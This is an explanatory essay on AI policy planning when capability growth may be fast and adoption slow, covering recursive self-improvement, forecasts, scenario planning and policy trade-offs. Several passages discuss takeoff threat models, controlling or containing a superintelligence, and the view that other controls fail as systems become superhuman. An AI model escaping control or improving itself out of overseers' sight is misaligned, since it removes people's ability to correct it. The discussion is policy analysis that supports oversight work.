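# Planning AI policy when takeoff may be fast or diffusion slow

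## The choice governments face

Governments are preparing for artificial intelligence without knowing how quickly it will improve or how quickly people will adopt it. Money and legislative time are short, so preparing for one kind of future usually means doing less about another. Suppose a government can fund only one new AI programme over the next five years. It could draw up emergency powers to halt a dangerous system and build a secure laboratory where officials test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time) before release. Or it could help firms and hospitals adopt existing AI by paying for staff training, better records and local trials.

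Hospitals need help testing AI tools before they rely on them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own checks. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs used to train it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. A hospital with the money to test such a tool on its own patients first is more likely to discover a flaw like this before it does much harm.

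Which programme is the better choice depends on whether takeoff is fast or diffusion is slow. In a fast takeoff, AI systems automate AI research, and capability rises over months or a few years, far faster than institutions can adjust. A government that had chosen the hospital programme would then be training staff on outdated tools, with no means of examining the systems that mattered. In slow diffusion, AI changes the economy and society over decades because firms, workers and regulators adopt it gradually, however capable the best systems are. The emergency powers might then go unused for years, and patients would have missed the benefits of the hospital programme.

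### Why progress might feed on itself

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) collects the classic statements of the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky one lasting weeks or less. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff over months or years is "moderate", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Even a moderate takeoff could be over before a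 ministry that needs two years to pass a law can respond.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into separate steps. Researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power. More capable systems then do part of the researchers' work, so the next improvement comes sooner. Whether this loop speeds up without extra people or chips depends on three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

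- *s* is the change in the amount of new algorithmic improvement per year when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient. It is low if the easy ideas have gone.
- *c* is the change in AI capability when algorithms are 1% more efficient.
- *r* is the change in new improvement per year when AI capability is 1% higher.

Progress accelerates by itself if *s* + (*r* × *c*) is greater than 1. At exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. With invented values of 0.5 for *s*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.8 for *r*, the sum is 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If AI systems become more useful in research and *r* rises to 1.2, the sum is 1.1, and each round of progress makes the next one proportionally faster.

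Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if AI did all of the research, the sum could fall short of 1 if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1, and *r* may also fall when research is limited by something AI cannot supply, such as human judgement about which experiments to run, computing power to run them, or good data. This is the main objection to fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues think the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

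Luuk adds that a test in the physical world takes the same time no matter how intelligent the system that proposed it is, but he grants that purely digital work largely escapes this limit. Since AI research is mostly digital, his point probably applies more to what a powerful system could do afterwards, in medicine or manufacturing, than to whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI starts.

Officials probably can't settle whether to plan for fast takeoff or slow diffusion by watching how fast AI is improving. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. Improvements that companies share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is. Self-amplification can later end if further improvements become harder to make.

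If the loop does take hold, the main problem for governments is timing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. New weapons, new means of seizing political power and new questions about the moral status of digital beings would arrive close together. Institutions would have to make decisions, many of them hard to reverse, faster than they were designed to.

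### Why use might lag far behind

The case for slow diffusion is compatible with the feedback loop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will take off at a single moment, but they say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods can be sped up arbitrarily. In their view, both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and methods have to pass through several further stages before they change anything outside a laboratory.

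They call developing new methods, such as large language models, *invention*. Its limits include the supply of hardware and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. *Innovation* is turning methods into products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of the knowledge in offices and factories is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation.

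*Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as in criminal justice or insurance, institutions mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical models because they are easier to check. The last stage, *diffusion*, is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require changes in law, social norms and how firms organise work. Electricity is the standard example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, productivity statistics showed little benefit from it. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave workers more autonomy.

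Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that all these limits apply to technologies that could not help with their own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system could perhaps redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor could not. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending in systems so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do become moot. How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends largely on what the limits are. Some are gaps in know-how, which AI might fill. Others are permissions, such as a regulator's licence, a union's agreement or a patient's consent to a trial, and it is much less obvious that more intelligence would make those come faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not allow a rapid scaling-up of experiments on people in any case.

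### Two questions and four futures

The public argument tends to place people on a single scale from "slow" to "fast", and the two camps encourage this a little. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article, describes both positions. The camp behind *AI 2027*, a written scenario in which AI automates AI research, expects the world to change radically within a decade, with progress that is continuous but accelerates sharply once AI does the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth. Each camp has one view of how quickly AI's capabilities will grow and another of how quickly AI will be put to use, and the two views happen to be both fast or both slow.

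They need not. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often run together:

- *Capability*: a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Deployment*: products and workflows in wide use include that ability.
- *Societal transformation*: the effects begin to show at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

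A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Their predictions also imply different deadlines. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, whereas a retraining scheme isn't needed until AI is deployed, though it has to be ready by then.

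Crossing the speed of capability with the speed of use gives four futures.

| | Use spreads over decades | Use spreads within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises over months or a few years** | AI companies race ahead while offices, hospitals and economic statistics look much as before | Science, security and the economy change together, and decisions pile up |
| **Capability rises gradually** | Regulators and firms learn sector by sector, as they did with electricity | Modest improvements spread at once, and jobs change without any breakthrough |

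Fast takeoff and slow diffusion can happen together, as in the top left of the table. According to Sarma and colleagues, some people find this combination especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the gains until a company decided to deploy them. A government reading only its economic statistics would conclude that it had plenty of time. The budget choice also changes, because the testing laboratory is urgent and the hospitals still need years of help. In the bottom right, where fairly ordinary AI spreads very quickly, neither programme is quite right, and the strain would fall on unemployment insurance and retraining.

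Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most paid work requires. The world could also end up in the top left if AI improved very fast at narrow tasks while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly.

The speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption affect each other. Wide use brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so slow adoption could eventually leave research short of money. Very capable systems might also remove obstacles to their own use. People disagree about how closely the two speeds are linked. Those who expect a gradual takeoff mostly think capability and use will advance together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge.

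### Planning without agreed odds

An insurer that sells fire cover faces *risk*. It cannot know which houses will burn, but it can estimate from long records roughly how many will. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model that produces them. AI policy is closer to deep uncertainty than to risk. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. Planners in this position often use *scenarios*, coherent descriptions of possible futures, to test plans rather than to predict what will happen.

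A government can respond in broadly three ways. The first is to plan for the most likely future. If ministers think slow diffusion is most likely, they put the whole budget into hospitals and firms. This approach is simple to explain and gives the best result if the forecast is right.

A policy's *regret* in a given future is the gap between what it achieves and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. In an invented example, the hospital programme scores 90 points under slow diffusion and 10 in a fast takeoff, while the powers and laboratory score 20 and 80. If a government chose the hospital programme and a fast takeoff followed, its regret would be 80 minus 10, or 70.

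The second response is to hedge across several futures. A *hedge* is a measure that gives up some benefit in the future thought likely to reduce the loss if another future comes. If a split budget scored 65 under slow diffusion and 60 in a takeoff, its regret would be 25 and 20 respectively. It would be a *robust policy*, one that performs acceptably across many futures even if it is the best in none of them. The example assumes that half a laboratory is worth something, which is not always true.

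A *no-regret measure* avoids the dilemma because it is worth its cost in every future considered. Employing officials with the technical skill to evaluate AI systems is a plausible example. A *scenario-specific measure* helps in one future but is wasted or harmful in another. Imposing strict safety requirements immediately is an example if they make sense only when very powerful AI is near.

The third response is to keep options open and act when evidence arrives. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, when a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters, making it an *open-weight model*, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Delaying publication preserves the choice of whether to publish, but researchers and small firms lack access in the meantime.

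Waiting in this way works best with *triggers*, which are observable events or thresholds, chosen in advance, that set off a prepared action or a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that governments should revise long-timeline assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. But such events can be hard to spot in time. AI companies hold the most informative evidence on how far AI has automated their research, and if *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is right, the self-improvement loop may close before the pace of progress reveals it. A government waiting for a trigger therefore needs to invest early in some way of seeing what is happening inside these companies.

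## What forecasts and measurements tell a planner

A minister who wants to plan for the most likely future can use measurements of how fast AI systems have improved and how much people use them, along with surveys of what informed people expect next. The measurements are fairly clear about the recent past, but the forecasts differ by decades.

### How fast capability has grown

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks these systems can finish. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes about half the time. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the horizon of frontier models rose from about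 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026.

That publication dates the 4-minute figure to March 2024, but the figure seems to belong to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, so the horizon's doubling time was three months if the climb began in 2024 and a little under five months if it began in 2023. Both are faster than the longer trend given by Sarma and colleagues, which is one doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a speed-up towards the end. On the seven-month trend, they say, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. If the speed-up lasted, agents could do so by late 2026 or early 2027.

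METR's tasks are too short to show whether this has happened. A working week is about 40 hours, but in May 2026 METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest model it had tested had already reached or passed that length. The horizon is also the task length at which a system fails half the time, and METR measures it on tasks much tidier than most jobs. The Government Office for Science warns against assuming that a system could work autonomously for as long in other settings.

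Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, become less informative as models improve. In 2020, GPT-3 answered about 43% of a broad knowledge test called MMLU correctly. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Companies can also tune a model to a test or see the questions beforehand. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. A planner can reasonably conclude from benchmarks that capability has risen quickly, but has less reason to trust any single estimate of the rate.

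### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Rapid improvement could also come from more chips and more researchers, so the most direct evidence of a self-improvement loop would be the share of frontier research that AI does and how much that affects the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues count internal productivity figures and records of who wrote which code among the most informative data. Outsiders mostly have only the companies' own accounts, and the companies have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", but a government can infer very little from that about how much sooner the model arrived.

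In an early independent test in 2024, Wijk and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. The agents did better when time was short, but the humans gained more from extra hours. Those agents are now about two years old, and METR's measurements suggest that the humans' advantage from longer working time has since shrunk.

Even a high share of automated research would not prove that a takeoff had begun. If each new improvement becomes twice as hard to find and AI doubles the amount of research done, progress continues at the old pace. Fast-rising scores and heavy use of AI inside the companies are therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loops cannot yet sustain an acceleration.

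### How far use has followed

People have taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and the Government Office for Science puts its weekly users at roughly 200 million in mid-2024 and around 800 million by late 2025. Use at work has been more limited. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI assisted with 3.35% of US working hours in 2024. The economists surveyed for the paper expected about 10% by 2030. User counts include people who ask a chatbot one question a week, even if their employer has changed nothing about how it works.

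Experiments on AI and productivity have found both gains and losses. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks the model could handle, but did substantially worse on tasks it couldn't. In a METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer systems have since surpassed those used in both experiments, but a government that relies on asking firms whether AI has helped could still be misled by similar errors.

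The effects on jobs are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI, so part of the cause may be something else.

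So far, the measurements fit fast capability growth with slow adoption better than they fit a single scale from slow to fast. The fit is loose because METR's horizon mainly covers software, and the absence of large effects on productivity has at least two explanations. Adoption may be slow, or firms may be in the early part of what economists call the *productivity J-curve*, in which they first spend on reorganising and retraining, and measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. The figures would look much the same in either case, possibly for years.

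### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Most long-range forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), but forecasters use the term for different events. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, publishes a running median. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate shorter-term predictions.

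| Who forecast, and when | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI as Metaculus defined it | 25% chance by 2048 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
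| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, spring 2026 | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |

The second and third rows come from the same survey. If machines can outperform people at every task, it is hard to see why automating every job should take another 69 years. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the systems, which would explain some of the gap, but they also treat the gap as evidence that the wording of the questions affects the answers. Many news reports and policy papers quote 2047 without the later date. The survey is also about three years old, which is a long time given METR's trend.

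Metaculus has an earlier date partly because it has to specify an event that someone can check, which is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do most remote office work before meeting it. The definition is also too loose because it doesn't require working independently over long periods, so an AI system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus also seems to attract forecasters who are unusually interested in AI.

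The Institute's panel forecast a much more demanding milestone, in which AI must beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that this happens, so a forecast without that assumption would be later. Differences between the questions therefore explain some of the 18-year gap between the panel and Metaculus, but how much is unclear, since nobody appears to have put both questions to both groups.

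### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

It is hard to base a budget on forecast dates for AGI. Karger and colleagues asked questions closer to what a planner needs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030 to economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and asked how likely each scenario was. They also asked for forecasts of the US economy, both overall and if a given scenario came true. An AI system counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The growth figures for slow and moderate progress come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

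| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of annual US growth around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.5% |

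Economists considered moderate progress most likely, but gave it less than a 50% chance. Superforecasters considered slow progress most likely, giving it 45.0%, compared with about 42% for moderate and 12.6% for rapid progress. The public split almost evenly between slow and moderate. Economists also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them gave slow progress a 60% chance or more, while another quarter gave it less than 17%, so two economists chosen at random could easily give a minister opposite advice.

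Karger and colleagues' survey also had no option for a stall in AI progress. Even its slow scenario involves fairly capable AI, so anyone who expected a stall could only choose "slow". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In one of them, progress stalls after 2025 because larger training runs yield less, investment drops or computing power runs short. The OECD considers all four plausible. The rise in METR's horizon in early 2026 is evidence against a stall that had already begun, but not against a later one.

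Small changes in a question's wording can also change what the answers mean. In a similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to vote "rapid", and so would answer 25% for an outcome they thought impossible. The Institute later corrected its description. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly, so their figures don't have this problem.

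Even in the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 2.5% when they made no assumption about AI. The United States last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists expected bigger effects on work, with labour force participation falling from about 62% to 55% by 2050 and roughly 10 million people leaving because of AI. They attributed the modest growth mainly to slow adoption, but also to ageing populations, trade conflict and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. AI experts forecast higher growth, of 5.3%.

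These results rest on a small and self-selected group. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed little, but it can't correct for a particular interest in AI among people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey.

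### How far to trust the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues grade the common signals of AI progress by how consistent and independent they are, not by how accurate they have been. They give a high grade to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates for AGI. *Scaling laws*, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power, get a medium grade because they could stop holding if methods change. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects get a low grade.

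The high grade for computing power is easy to defend. The amount used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and outsiders can estimate it without relying on companies' claims about what their models can do. But that growth doesn't show what models will be able to do with the extra computing power. The high grade for investment seems generous. Five large technology companies spent about $448 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Karger and colleagues cite. But the firms that spend most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, and a firm may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind. The shift in dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters read one another's work and often share social circles, so five of them moving their dates together may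 amount to fewer than five pieces of evidence.

Specific dates get a low grade because AGI forecasters have no track record. Nobody can check who is good at predicting AGI until it arrives, and people who forecast short-term questions well may not do as well on this one. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. People have tended to predict that AGI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction, though this finding comes from a small dataset.

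Most of the large changes in forecasts have been towards earlier dates. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers moved their date 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

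Forecasts can also be too early. Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, while METR's measurements were still climbing steeply. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and that prediction is only now becoming testable. Past revisions don't justify a rule such as subtracting another ten years from current forecasts because earlier ones were too late. A forecaster who has already corrected for past surprises may now be too early.

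Forecasts can also change what they describe. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talent, which may bring it nearer, and a prediction of slow progress may deprive the field of both. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip companies planned around. A government that publishes a central forecast should expect companies and investors to react to it.

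### What more data could settle

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If all of the variation came from individual uncertainty, every expert would give the same wide range of dates, and new evidence would probably narrow it for everyone. But if the experts were each sure of a different date, new evidence would help only if they agreed on what it meant.

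Evidence should settle some of the open questions, including whether existing methods can produce general intelligence if developers keep scaling them up. Sarma and colleagues think the best test will be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems or only score higher on familiar ones. That answer will come with time, if the tests are good enough. A government could learn more about the automation of AI research, and learn it sooner, by obtaining AI companies' data than by waiting.

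The speed of adoption is harder to settle, because both sides can explain the same figures. Flat productivity statistics fit slow diffusion, but those who expect a takeoff can reply that the statistics can't be used to predict the effects of far more capable systems. Economists' estimates also vary widely. Aghion and Bunel estimated productivity gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year from the share of work tasks that AI could take over. Acemoglu used the same approach and estimated about 0.07. They disagree mainly about how many of those tasks are worth automating and how soon firms will automate them.

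Discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate. A year of rapid progress hasn't closed them either. Between the first and eighth waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original answer on a scale of how much AI will change society, and 11% moved down by more than one point. Still, some people are updating, as the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the single most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

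Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about the effects of AI progress, not about how much progress there will be. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people differ over how capable AI will become and largely agree on the economics. To test this, the researchers used each respondent's forecasts, with their ranges, for the economy overall and under rapid AI progress to estimate how much each kind of disagreement contributed. The method has weaknesses. Between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, gave inconsistent answers, and the method assumes that everyone understood "rapid" in roughly the same way. If the finding is right, a government that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still face most of the economists' disagreement about growth and jobs.

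## Which preparations carry over and which conflict

More data may not settle the disagreement over forecasts in time, but a government can still work out what each policy would do in a fast takeoff and under slow diffusion. Some policies help in both cases, while others protect people in one case in ways that make the other more dangerous.

| Policy | In a fast takeoff | In slow diffusion | Conflict |
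|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and model testing | Officials can spot dangerous abilities before release | Regulators can check the products people use | Little |
| Cyber and biological defence | Buys time, but may be too weak | Protects against people who misuse AI | Little |
| Limits on open-weight models | Stop dangerous models spreading beyond recall | Weaken competition, research and defence | Strong |
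| Licensing, or a few secure developers | Leaves fewer places to monitor | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Strong |
| Export controls | May preserve time for safety work | Do nothing for adoption at home | Moderate |
| Subsidised adoption | Helps defenders, but may spread unsafe systems | Brings the benefits sooner | Depends on the use |
| Retraining | Fails if AI learns the new jobs first | Helps workers change jobs | Moderate |
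| Income support and tax reform | Cushions sudden losses, if ready in time | Cushions losses in particular occupations | Little, if taxes on AI stay low at first |
| Slowing frontier development | Buys time for safety work | Delays benefits and needs intrusive enforcement | Strong |

People dispute many of these entries, and some depend on how a government designs the policy.

### Policies that both camps support

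In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor went to a workshop where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. That November, the two camps published their joint article in Asterisk, which includes several policies they all support:

- Developers of frontier AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training and at the end of it.
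- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to follow what AI can do and how far its use has spread.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- AI should spread through the economy, though not into everything as fast as possible.
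- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

Transparency helps in both futures, but for different reasons. If takeoff is fast, it may be the only way for officials to learn in time that AI is automating research inside a company. If diffusion is slow, reports of accidents and misuse show regulators which uses cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, draws on news reports, so it mostly contains what journalists chose to cover.

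Technical staff are useful in both futures too. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in expertise, model evaluation, trend tracking and forums for international coordination regardless of timelines, because none of these depends on a particular kind of AI. But the staff would mostly test unreleased frontier models for dangerous abilities in a takeoff, while in slow diffusion they would more often check products like the sepsis tool in the places that use them. Someone who can tell whether a model is able to attack a power grid may know little about hospital records, so a ministry hiring experts still has to decide which kind it needs.

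A policy worth having in both futures can still arrive too late if takeoff is fast. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they discuss wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. A government worried about a takeoff should therefore probably begin with the measures that work soonest. A legal right to see companies' test results could be useful within months, whereas a new research institute might need years to recruit its staff.

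The agreement between the two camps also depends on a shared forecast that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best people can do but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* camp agreed only barely, with median dates between 2030 and 2035. Until strong AGI arrives, both camps expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. The joint list therefore mainly covers what to do before strong AGI arrives.

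The camps may support the same policy but expect different things from it. Both want more research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations, and both say it shouldn't be the only safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* predicts that those other ways will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which makes alignment essential. So the camps could easily agree to fund the research but disagree about how much to spend.

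### Whether resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to centre on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They doubt that governments can identify most risks before people use a technology, and lawsuits afterwards run into the difficulty of proving what caused the harm. Resilience means preparing in advance so that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, does less damage. They sort the possible measures into four groups:

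1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for instance by funding research on risks, hiring technical experts and improving public understanding of AI.
3. Direct protections, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, defences against known risks and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.
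4. Spreading power, by encouraging competition and open-weight releases, making AI widely available for defence and having several regulators instead of one.

They call everything except spreading power "no regret". They accept that spreading power might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend that governments pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

Phishing shows how resilience would work against cyber attacks. A criminal who asks an AI model for a persuasive email makes the same request as a marketer. The model can't distinguish them, because the list of targets and the stolen passwords are in the criminal's own software. Training the model to refuse would hurt the marketer and do little to stop the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote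 the message. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them, as Google has done with open-source programs.

They take the same approach to biological weapons, arguing that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works just as well against terrorists who use AI as against those who don't. This is probably right if AI helps attackers follow known methods. If AI helped someone design an unfamiliar pathogen, screening orders against a list of known ones could miss it, so governments would also need better ways to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

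*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI almost entirely but accepts that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation may still hold. Its author considers biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI would only have to reduce the skill needed to make a pathogen, not act on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, though they object to treating bioterrorism as an AI risk. The two sides could therefore support much the same budget for biodefence.

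The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary defences will be too weak once AI surpasses people. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password will protect you from everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies use good cybersecurity, but they also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The project thinks a superintelligent system needs a similar check on its loyalties, so it prioritises alignment over ordinary defences such as email filters. It still values controls on weaker systems, because they give people time to find something better.

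Resilience measures may also come too late. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's defences protect people from AI systems that have already been deployed. The AI Futures Project expects the most important early use of AI to take place inside AI companies, which face little regulation and are already good at using their own models. Email filters and laboratory suppliers would have no role at that stage, and a company could build a very capable system before any outside defence had been tested against it.

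Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI system's power are external, such as the need for a regulator's licence, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also say that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals than for an AI company's own research, where nobody outside has to approve the next step. They acknowledge that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly. A government that relied on resilience alone could therefore see its whole plan fail at once.

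### Restricting access to powerful AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use *nonproliferation* for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They don't think a government can simply compromise between nonproliferation and resilience. A government would want to concentrate power and control AI centrally to contain a superintelligence, but it would want to prevent that concentration in order to protect people from terrorists, authoritarian politicians and exploitative companies that use ordinary AI.

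They also make a practical argument that keeping restrictions effective would take increasingly harsh measures and unprecedented cooperation between countries. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licensing rules, and data centres get harder to monitor as training needs fewer chips.

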